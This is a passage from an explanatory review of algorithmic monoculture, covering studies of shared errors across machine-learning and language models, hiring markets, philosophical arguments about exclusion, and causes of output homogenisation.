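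Their models also predicted different things about each person. Someone whom all three census models failed had received wrong predictions about employment, income and insurance. That is different from being turned down by three employers for the same kind of job.

Even so, the near-equal error rates show that sets of systems can have the same accuracy and still differ in how many people they all fail. Developers could in principle choose models whose errors overlap less, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes a training method that controls joint error directly.

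### A result that went the other way

Bommasani and colleagues then tested whether sharing a pretrained model has the same effect. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and trained one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They built each pair of models in three ways: from scratch on CelebA, by fine-tuning all of the pretrained model CLIP, or by leaving CLIP unchanged and training only a new last layer. The hypothesis predicted the most homogenisation when CLIP stayed unchanged, because the two models would share everything except the last layer, and the least when the models started from scratch.

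The models trained from scratch turned out to be the most homogeneous. Among the models based on CLIP, those that left it unchanged were more homogeneous than those that fine-tuned it, as predicted. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch had picked up peculiarities of CelebA, while CLIP's much larger and more varied training data kept the others from doing so.

If that explanation is right, the result is less contradictory than it first appears. Two models trained from scratch on the same photographs share all of their training data, even though they share no pretrained parameters. The comparison is then between models that share one narrow dataset and models that share a narrow dataset plus a very broad one. For a curator, the breadth of a shared dataset might then matter more than whether it is shared. But the team did not test the explanation, for instance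 by pretraining on a narrower collection.

A parallel experiment with text fitted the hypothesis better. The team adapted RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to four tasks, including judging film reviews and detecting hate speech. Homogenisation was highest when they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a final layer. However, a method that altered less than 0.1 per cent of RoBERTa's parameters produced about as much homogenisation as one that could alter all of them, so the number of shared parameters poorly predicts how similar the failures will be. The texts for the four tasks came from different people, so the team could measure homogenisation only for groups, defined by whether a text used male or female words.

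### Products on the market

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for shared failures in commercial products. They used an earlier audit that had run the same 11 datasets through companies' services every year from 2020 to 2022. The audit covered three competing services for each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands and judging whether a review was positive. The services came from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu.

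In all 11 datasets, the three services failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The table shows five of these datasets. The expected figure is the product of the three services' failure rates.

| Dataset | Failure rate of each service (%) | All three fail (%) | Expected (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FER+) | 15.6, 31.6, 32.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 4 |
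| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7, 25.9, 47.2 | 12.9 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9, 2.5, 8.1 | 1.0 | 0.004 | About 260 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6, 21.9, 48.4 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Chinese takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0, 15.1, 18.1 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 22 |

The dataset with the fewest shared failures has the highest ratio, because services that are rarely wrong would almost never all be wrong on the same input by chance. The percentages matter more to users. Microsoft's service was the most accurate on spoken digits, but about three-fifths of its errors were on recordings that both competitors also got wrong, so switching to either one would not have helped the people in those recordings.

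Improvements to a service did little to reduce the failures it shared with both competitors. Toups and colleagues examined every case in which a service became at least half a percentage point more accurate from one year to the next. On average, 27 per cent of the service's earlier mistakes were on examples that both competitors also got wrong, but only 10 per cent of its corrections were. Amazon's error rate on the takeaway reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, but the number of reviews that all three services got wrong did not fall. Amazon corrected its mistakes on 78 of these reviews and made new mistakes on 78 others that both competitors were already getting wrong.

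In a separate test, the team compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions whose true diagnoses were known from biopsies. For the darkest skin tones, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and for the lightest, 1.5 points less often. Someone with dark skin was therefore less likely to benefit from a second model's opinion. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin tone, but their outcomes were more homogeneous than the models' for every skin tone. The test included only two models and two dermatologists, so others might behave differently.

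### Hard cases as a rival explanation

Systems can fail on the same examples because those examples are hard. Any speech recogniser may mistranscribe a recording with a lorry passing in the background, whatever its training data.

Differences in difficulty between cases can create a high ratio even if the systems share no training data. Suppose three systems each fail on 40 per cent of the hardest fifth of cases and 2.5 per cent of the rest, so each fails on 10 per cent overall. If they fail independently within each group, all three fail on 0.2 × 0.4³ + 0.8 × 0.025³ = 1.28 per cent of cases. The ratio is nearly 13, because multiplying the overall failure rates gives only 0.1 per cent.

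Toups and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the commercial services. For most datasets, the model fitted best when 20 or 30 per cent of examples were hard and the failure rate on those examples was two to five times the overall rate. They regard these values as quite extreme and think difficulty explains only part of the pattern.

They also used people's judgements to identify hard examples. Ten people had labelled each face in FER+, and the services failed together more often on faces the labellers disagreed about. But the services also failed together more often than expected on faces that all or nearly all of the labellers agreed on. The results differed for the skin photographs. On the 356 that both dermatologists had diagnosed correctly, the models failed together almost exactly as often as they would if they failed independently. On the 155 that both dermatologists got wrong,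 the models both failed together and were right together more often than expected, which difficulty alone does not obviously explain.

Allowing for difficulty creates another problem, because researchers usually have to infer it from the examples that many models get wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement depend on how the baseline treats difficulty, and on which models and questions a study includes. If every model in a study learned from the same flawed dataset, the examples that dataset covers badly would look hard, and adjusting for difficulty would remove the effect the study was meant to measure. The same problem affects research on correlated errors in language models.

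Toups and colleagues expect that shared training data partly explains the overlap in the commercial services' failures, but they could not test this because the companies disclose too little about how they built the services. Their study is strong evidence that competing products fail on the same examples, but it does not show how much of the overlap comes from shared datasets.

### Shared software in hiring

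Where employers use the same finished model, the cause is much clearer. According to Bommasani and colleagues, about 700 companies used screening software from one vendor, HireVue, in 2021. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studies models from another vendor, pymetrics, and presents the first large-scale evidence that hiring algorithms in actual use lead to some applicants being rejected everywhere they apply. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so anyone a model rejected at one company would also be rejected at the others that used it.

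An applicant would have to send 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The figure of 10 is consistent with each application having about an even chance, because 0.5¹⁰ is just under 0.1 per cent. The study also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the number of applicants whom every firm rejected was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

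Bommasani and colleagues cite research on large American employers in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in decisions about which applicants to contact. Applicants facing that bias had a better chance at the remaining firms. If all the firms had used the same model, with the average amount of bias, those applicants would have had no less biased firms to apply to.

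These results concern shared models. Sharing only a dataset makes employers' decisions less alike than sharing a model does, because two companies that train different models on the same records may still disagree about many applicants.

### When arbitrary exclusion becomes a wrong

Bommasani and colleagues build on a moral argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). Creel and Hellman start with a single employer who uses an arbitrary rule that does not help find good workers, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that the rule does not wrong the people it excludes, because an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. The rule would wrong them if it served to exclude a race or a sex, or if the employer had promised to use other criteria.

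A model can learn rules like this by accident. If the few graduates of a certain college in its training data happened to be bad employees, it may mark down everyone who went there. This would do the graduates little harm if only one employer used the model, but if most employers use it, they are shut out of a large part of the job market. Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion on this scale requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none.

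On this view, the exclusion is wrong because of its scale, and its arbitrariness matters only because it leaves the exclusion without a justification. A model could therefore pass every standard test of fairness between groups and still wrong individuals, if it misjudges the same people wherever they apply. Breaking up a monopoly may also not be enough. Creel and Hellman expect competing firms that train on the same few datasets to pick up the same accidental rules. Their example is ImageNet, a dataset from which many different models learned to rely on backgrounds and textures, and so mistook a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion.

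The objection depends on how much of someone's life the exclusion affects. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that people in a just society must be able to deal with one another as equals. Being turned away by every employer, college or lender prevents someone from taking part in society on equal terms, while missing out on one job does not. Getting a first acceptance therefore matters far more than getting a second. An average error rate cannot show this difference.

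*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply, questions whether monoculture raises people's risk of being excluded from every opportunity. Its more serious objection is that society learns less when every decision-maker uses the same algorithm than it would from many different judgements.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan developed an argument of this kind mathematically, without assuming unfair treatment or an unexpected shock like the ones that kill crops. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a somewhat more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms choose in a random order, and the second takes the best remaining person on its list.

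An invented example with three candidates shows what can go wrong. In the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a constant factor. In this example, the factor is 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.15 for the algorithm's, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate.

| | Each firm ranks separately | Both use the algorithm |
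|---|---|---|
| A given ranking puts the best candidate first | 57.1% | 59.5% |
| One of the firms hires the best candidate | 88.4% | 87.1% |

If two firms use the same hiring algorithm and it wrongly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. If they rank candidates separately, the second firm may notice someone the first overlooked. In this example, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but together they hire better people if neither uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because each driver has a reason to take it.

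They proved that under the Mallows model, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect. Under another model of error, sharing makes no difference, and under a third, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The losses can also be small. In one of their examples, the firms' total gain from hiring was about 4 per cent lower with the shared algorithm, and in a simulation with three firms, each firm's average gain fell from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare there.

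### Who gains when the number of jobs is fixed

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, challenge the assumption that monoculture leaves more people with nothing. If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs and every job is filled, 500 people will be left without a job, so a shared algorithm changes which people miss out but not how many.

In their model, every applicant has a true value that all firms want to know, but each firm sees only an estimate with random error. Under monoculture, the firms share one estimate. Under polyculture, each firm makes its own. Firms set a minimum score and make offers to everyone above it, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

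When firms share an estimate, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite job. When firms judge separately, offers are spread across more people, many of whom have to settle for a firm lower on their list. On average, monoculture therefore places applicants at firms they rank higher.

Firms do worse under monoculture, when they all share one estimate of each applicant. With separate estimates, an applicant needs only one firm to score them highly, so their highest score matters most. If very large errors are rare enough, that score is a good guide to true value, and almost all the jobs go to the strongest applicants as the number of firms grows. With a shared estimate, one error can leave a strong applicant without any job. Some applicants are therefore more likely to get their first choice under monoculture but also more likely to get nothing, so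 which system they would prefer depends on how they feel about risk.

People who can afford to apply widely also do better under polyculture, since each application is another chance of a high score. Peng and Garg cite American college admissions figures showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were two and a half times as likely to have attended a private high school. In their model, extra applications make no difference when the score is shared.

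Their argument also exposes a weakness in the homogenisation ratio when it counts rejections, because a higher ratio does not always mean that more people are excluded. Suppose two firms have 50 jobs between them and 100 equally good applicants. If they share a score, both make offers to the same 50 people. Both firms reject the same half of the applicants, so the ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 2. If they judge separately, each must reject about 71 applicants for the two to make 50 hires in total, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, and the ratio is 1. In both cases, 50 applicants are left without a job.

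This reply applies to jobs and college places, whose number may be fixed, but not to speech recognition or medical diagnosis. If every available model misses the same woman's pneumonia, no other patient gets a better diagnosis as a result. Peng and Garg also assume that all firms want the same people and that errors in the estimates are random. They say their results do not address the concern that monoculture could spread racial or other biases. If a shared dataset led every firm to underrate one group, the number of jobs would stay the same, but that group would get fewer of them.

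### When everyone is right to say no

Bommasani and colleagues accept that some people can justifiably be rejected everywhere, such as someone who applies to work as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam. Suppose 1,000 people apply to three law firms, and 100 of them have not passed. Each firm rejects those 100 and, independently of the others, a fifth of the remaining 900. Each firm therefore rejects 28 per cent of applicants. If all their decisions were independent, 2.2 per cent of applicants would be rejected by all three. The actual figure is about 10.7 per cent, so the ratio of actual to expected rejections is nearly 5. Among the 900 qualified applicants the ratio is 1, so all of the homogenisation comes from the bar exam requirement, which the firms are right to share.

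None of the arguments against monoculture is a reason to reject this rule, which is not arbitrary and protects clients as well as the firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument relies on a second opinion catching the first one's mistakes, but a second firm would only look at the same exam result. If only mistaken rejections counted as failures, these 100 people would be left out of the calculation, provided that their exam results are correct. If the examiners mixed up two candidates' papers, every firm would repeat the mistake, just as every model trained on a shared dataset can repeat an error in its labels.

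The case is harder when a borrower really is unlikely to repay, because every bank then has a sound commercial reason to refuse the loan. Creel and Hellman nevertheless suggest that when the exclusion is wide enough, a company's own interests may not justify it. On this view, some shared rejections are objectionable even when the data are accurate and complete, and the remedy has to come from outside the dataset, for example through public guarantees for small loans.

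## How alike the errors and outputs of language models are

Language models are a useful test of the fourth premise because hundreds of them have answered the same questions and most developers use text from the same web crawl. The models can make the same mistakes on questions with a right answer, which is a form of outcome homogenisation. When a request has no right answer, such as writing a poem, their answers can also vary less than those of human writers.

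### Pairs of models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected answers from two public leaderboards. 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 71 had answered 14,042 on Stanford's HELM. The team also asked 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

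Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

agreement = (questions on which both chose the same wrong option) ÷ (questions both got wrong)

Each HELM question has three wrong options, so when two models both answer wrongly, random guessing would lead them to choose the same option a third of the time. The average pair did so 60 per cent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected from guessing.

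The team then estimated how much each shared feature adds to two models' agreement. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and having the same basic design 7.6. On HELM, the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate rose to about 74 per cent.

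Most of the agreement on HELM is therefore between models from different companies. In the oddest case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

To find out what this could mean for job applicants, Kim and colleagues simulated a market of 20 firms with the same job description. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants whom its model ranked highest. If the firms had chosen at random, an applicant's chance of rejection by all 20 would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. When the firms used different language models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If all the firms had used one model, they would have rejected the same 75 per cent.

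Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but much less than independent decisions would have. Random choice is also a harsh standard for comparison, because some of the 20 per cent may have been clearly unsuitable for the job.

When each firm could hire only one person, the results supported Peng and Garg's theory of job markets. When all firms shared one model, applicants who found work got jobs they ranked higher. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold rise when firms chose at random. Firms hired the best people when they used each developer's latest model. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but also more accurate.

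### Tempting answers and hard questions

The one-in-three baseline assumes that all the wrong options are equally attractive, but some are usually more attractive than others. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and the wrong options are Sydney, Perth and Hobart, most people who get it wrong will say Sydney. Suppose that on every HELM question, 76 per cent of mistaken models chose one wrong option and 12 per cent chose each of the other two. Two mistaken models choosing independently would then pick the same wrong option 0.76² + 0.12² + 0.12² = 61 per cent of the time, almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found.

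Jo and two co-authors, one of whom had worked on the earlier study, analysed the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing. They treated every answer option as a separate item that a model could handle correctly, by choosing it if it was right or rejecting it if it was wrong:

P(model *j* handles option *i* correctly) = Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the option is, *a*ᵢ is how much ability helps with it, and Φ converts the total into a probability. A tempting wrong option counts as a hard item. Allowing for difficulty in this way sharply reduced the models' excess agreement, and for some pairs changed it from strongly positive to slightly negative.

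However, researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. In the invented example below, models A and B come from the same company, C and D come from two others, and each model gets two of four questions wrong.

| Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

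If difficulty plays no part, A and B each have an even chance of missing any question, so on average they should both miss one of the four. They both miss questions 3 and 4, which looks like monoculture. But an analyst who allows for difficulty using only A's and B's answers will conclude that those two questions are very hard and the others very easy. The analyst would then expect any two models to miss exactly questions 3 and 4, so A and B would no longer seem to share more errors than expected.

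When the study includes all four models, a quarter of them miss each of the first two questions and three-quarters miss each of the other two. Two models would then be expected to share 2 × 0.25² + 2 × 0.75² = 1.25 missed questions, so some of the excess reappears. If the analyst judges difficulty by C and D alone, all four questions are equally hard and the expected number is again one.

The same thing happened with real answers. When Jo estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed to agree hardly more than they would by chance. As Jo added models from other companies, the OpenAI models' excess agreement appeared. The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so statistics alone cannot determine how much agreement is excessive.

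The paper does not settle whether the models in HELM are independent or all so alike that their similarity cannot be detected from the data. The Hugging Face data cover more varied models and provide better evidence of monoculture. Those models fell into two clusters that matched who had built them, and specialising in different subjects did not explain the split.

Some of the shared structure in language models' errors has nothing to do with knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When he reordered the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. It also depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After he corrected for guessing, only a marginal excess remained, which he linked to that model and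 two pairs of near-duplicates.

### Forecasts and combined answers

Forecasting can test whether models make similar errors without using multiple-choice questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed it.

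Spiro contrasts this figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. But all forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcomes, which by itself raises the correlation. Two people who gave every event a 40 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never met or read the same news. The human range is a fair comparison only if it was calculated in the same way on similar questions.

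Correlated errors reduce the value of asking several models. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. For Spiro's three models, the formula gives about 1.2 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet against one another on questions with two possible answers. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.70, or 1.43.

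The team also compared similar-sized models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4. The average correlation was 0.68 between runs of one model but 0.40 between models from different families. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Newer models can be even more alike on a narrow task. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between the errors of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 34 quantities from four statistical problems. Part of the overlap arose because the models tended to misread the task, estimating how strongly a variable goes with the outcome overall instead of its effect with the other variables held fixed. People make that mistake too, so it need not come from a shared dataset.

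Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked which pairs of models share mistakes. They tested 38 models from 20 providers, including GPT-5.6 and versions of Grok and Granite, on ten benchmarks. They also collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together:

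distance = (*C*(*xy*) − smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) ÷ larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

*C* is the size of a compressed text, and *xy* is the two texts joined. If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400) ÷ 500 = 0.6. Answers with similar phrasing and structure compress better together, so they have a lower distance. The researchers repeated the calculation with the characters of each answer shuffled and kept only the part of the distance that they could not predict from the shuffled versions.

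Models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers, though the correlation was modest (−0.22, controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning). Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Differences in the meaning of open-ended answers hardly predicted shared mistakes. Two models can therefore give similar answers to creative prompts without being especially likely to fail on the same questions.

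### Answers to open-ended requests

The best-known study of output homogenisation is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It took 100 requests that people had made to chatbots and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. The paper reports results for 25 of the models in detail. To compare two answers, the study converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists.

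The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

The comparison group was random pairs of answers, whose similarity was between 0.1 and 0.2. Such pairs usually answer different requests, so one answer might be about iPhone cases and the other about oxygen. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that. They took answers from 43 of the original models and measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

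| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | About 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 20 to 32% |
| Same request, repeated answers from one model | – | 61% |

Much of the apparent likeness therefore comes from answering the same request. This doesn't explain all of it, since the figure in the last row is two to three times the one above it, but that row describes repetition by a single model. The averages between different models, 0.71 to 0.82, are much closer to the level for different ideas.

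Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that models give some answers more often than others. Of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent used a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often people do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that most came from chatbots. Kim and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more similar to one another than people's answers were.

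*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' answers with the kind of material they learn from. It found that the answers varied less than the source data, for both text and code, although it could not examine the models' full training sets. By that standard, a model can be too uniform even if its training data are varied.

### What people finally produce

People can edit or reject what a model offers, so uniform outputs need not lead to uniform work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, between 2019 and mid-2026. The comparison group was programs submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

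Programs that use random numbers often set a starting value, called a seed, so that others can repeat the results. The value is arbitrary, but programmers have long liked 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out to 92 per cent in May 2026.

Burtch then measured similarity within each contest both by comparing the literal code, including variable names, and by using a model that represents what code is meant to do. The literal code became more alike after ChatGPT's release, including among people who had competed before it, but the approaches people took did not change significantly. He attributes this to contestants still choosing the method themselves but leaving routine details to the assistant.

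The result for approaches is less certain than the result for wording. After ChatGPT's release, the literal distance between submissions, which measures wording, fell by an extra 0.0017 a month. For approaches, the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so a fall of the same size is possible. Contests where more code comments looked AI-written also had slightly more similar approaches. Kaggle rewards people for beating the standard solution, so people who write for other reasons may accept more of what a model suggests.

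### Separating the possible causes

Both shared pretraining data and later training could make models alike. After fine-tuning, many developers use preference training, which uses pairs of replies to make the model more likely to give the preferred one. If most developers' raters prefer the same kind of reply, their models could become more alike even if they shared no pretraining data.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes the similarity of a model's answers to the training stages after pretraining. It compared Alibaba's Qwen3-14B before and after those stages, using ten answers from each version to each of 200 questions. The pretrained model gave an average of 9.26 different answers per question, and the finished model gave 3.58. However, the test counted answers as different if they shared too few pairs of words, so it could have counted two phrasings of one idea as two answers.

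Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that models' preferences for particular metaphors are already present after pretraining. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five subjects they would test. When asked for metaphors on those subjects, the model had a favourite comparison for four of the five. It had learned the format from fine-tuning, but the favourites must have come from pretraining.

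Fortier and colleagues then tried to change the model's most common metaphors through fine-tuning. When they added one example of the metaphor the model already used most for each subject, that metaphor appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of its answers. When they instead added a food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That conclusion is too strong, because the model did adopt the sandwich metaphor when they repeated the example five to seven times.

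The two accounts can both be true if pretraining determines a model's most common answer and later training determines how often the model gives it. Suppose two companies' models each compare time to a river in half of their answers, and their other answers never match. The models will agree 25 per cent of the time. If later training raises the share of river answers to 80 per cent in each model, they will agree 64 per cent of the time, even if the companies share no fine-tuning data. But if pretraining had given the models different most common answers, making each model repeat its own more often would have made their outputs less alike.

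Copying from other models is a third possible cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examined versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developer publishes its training data and copies saved after each stage. Two versions share the same pretrained model. Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a broader mixture, including answers from several GPT models. The table shows how much variety in meaning each stage removed or restored across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

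| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Training with rewards for correct answers | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

A version that skipped the first two stages and trained only with rewards kept 93 per cent. The largest loss came when the model learned from only two teachers, and the broader mixture restored some of the variety. This suggests that copying a few models narrows a model's outputs, but the two mixtures also differed in format and subject matter, so the comparison does not prove it.

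A model that makes fewer mistakes will vary less, so the same study measured how much of the narrowing came from getting more answers right. Among correct answers alone, 38 per cent of the loss in variety remained on short programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. Greater accuracy therefore explains most of the loss in programming but little of it in following instructions. It cannot explain the loss in story-writing, where variety fell by 63 per cent.

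Preference training can also make a model's errors more alike across repeated runs. Begin and colleagues compared models just before and just after preference training, with everything else the same. In Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama, the correlation between errors in repeated runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. In a different Llama model it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but before preference training that model did little better than guessing.

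These comparisons are the best evidence on cause because they follow one model through its training. But they measure how similar one model's answers are to each other. None shows that preference training makes two companies' models more alike, although the river example shows how it could.

None of these experiments varied the pretraining data either. Even if a favourite answer comes from pretraining, a shared dataset may not be responsible, since any large collection of English text will contain comparisons of time to a river. A direct test would be to pretrain models on separately collected datasets, give them identical later training, and check whether they agreed less than models pretrained on the same data. Observational studies cannot replace this test. Spiro lists overlapping data, similar preference training and similar designs as possible reasons for his forecasting result, and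 says that his study cannot tell them apart. He also found that people's forecasts made before ChatGPT tended to err on the same topics as the models', which suggests that the models learned human biases, though this comparison covers only five topics.

### Cultural effects

The studies of shared errors do not show whether the errors fall more heavily on one sex, ethnic group or region. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) comes closest. In it, four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about features of 300 writing systems. If each model had independently been wrong on a fifth of the questions, all four would have been wrong on about five. The paper argues that the models' answers about writing follow an imperial pattern, but it does not examine how well the models serve the people who use those scripts.

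Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, compared Indians and Americans writing with and without AI suggestions. They recruited 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each wrote four short pieces in English, three about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and one asking a boss for leave. Randomly selected participants from each country received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the others wrote alone.

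With AI suggestions, people from the same country wrote more alike, and the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. The suggestions affected both the subjects people chose and how they described them, and some Indians explained their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival.

Suggestions supplied 53 per cent of the Indians' text and 42 per cent of the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, because each suggestion they accepted saved them more effort. But the total saving was similar. Indians finished 35 per cent faster with suggestions and Americans 30 per cent faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

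This is good evidence that one model can shift a group's writing towards another culture's. The experiment used only GPT-4o, so it does not show that several models would shift writing in the same direction, or that a shared dataset is the cause. In a preliminary trial, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave an Indian context, so it had evidently learned enough about India to make them. Without that context, it offered Western examples. That default could come from the proportions in its pretraining data, its later training, or the English phrases that opened the essays.

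## Correcting one shared dataset or keeping many separate ones

Curators can keep a shared dataset and repair it, or communities and developers can build separate datasets under different rules. A single repair to a shared dataset could in principle reach every later user, including those who lack the resources to make it themselves. But the curator of a shared dataset will always overlook some people, and separate curators might at least overlook different people.

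### Repairing ImageNet

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, examined ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people, which held about 8 per cent of its 14 million pictures. The category names came from WordNet, a database of English words that dates from the last century and includes slurs. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 categories as offensive or as potentially offensive if misapplied, such as those for religions or sexual orientations. The flagged categories contained about 600,000 pictures.

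The team judged that only 158 of the other 1,239 categories could be recognised by sight. A picture can't show whether a stranger is a philanthropist, for example, so that label mostly reflects the annotators' assumptions. The team planned to remove the flagged categories from ImageNet and advised developers to train only on the 158.

Crowd workers then labelled the sex, skin colour and age of the people in the remaining pictures. For ethical reasons, the team decided not to publish these labels and planned a website that would select a balanced set of pictures on request. But selection can only remove pictures, so if 100 of 1,000 pictures of programmers show women, a balanced set will contain those 100 pictures and 100 pictures of men. This weakens the association between men and programming but gives a model no new examples of women.

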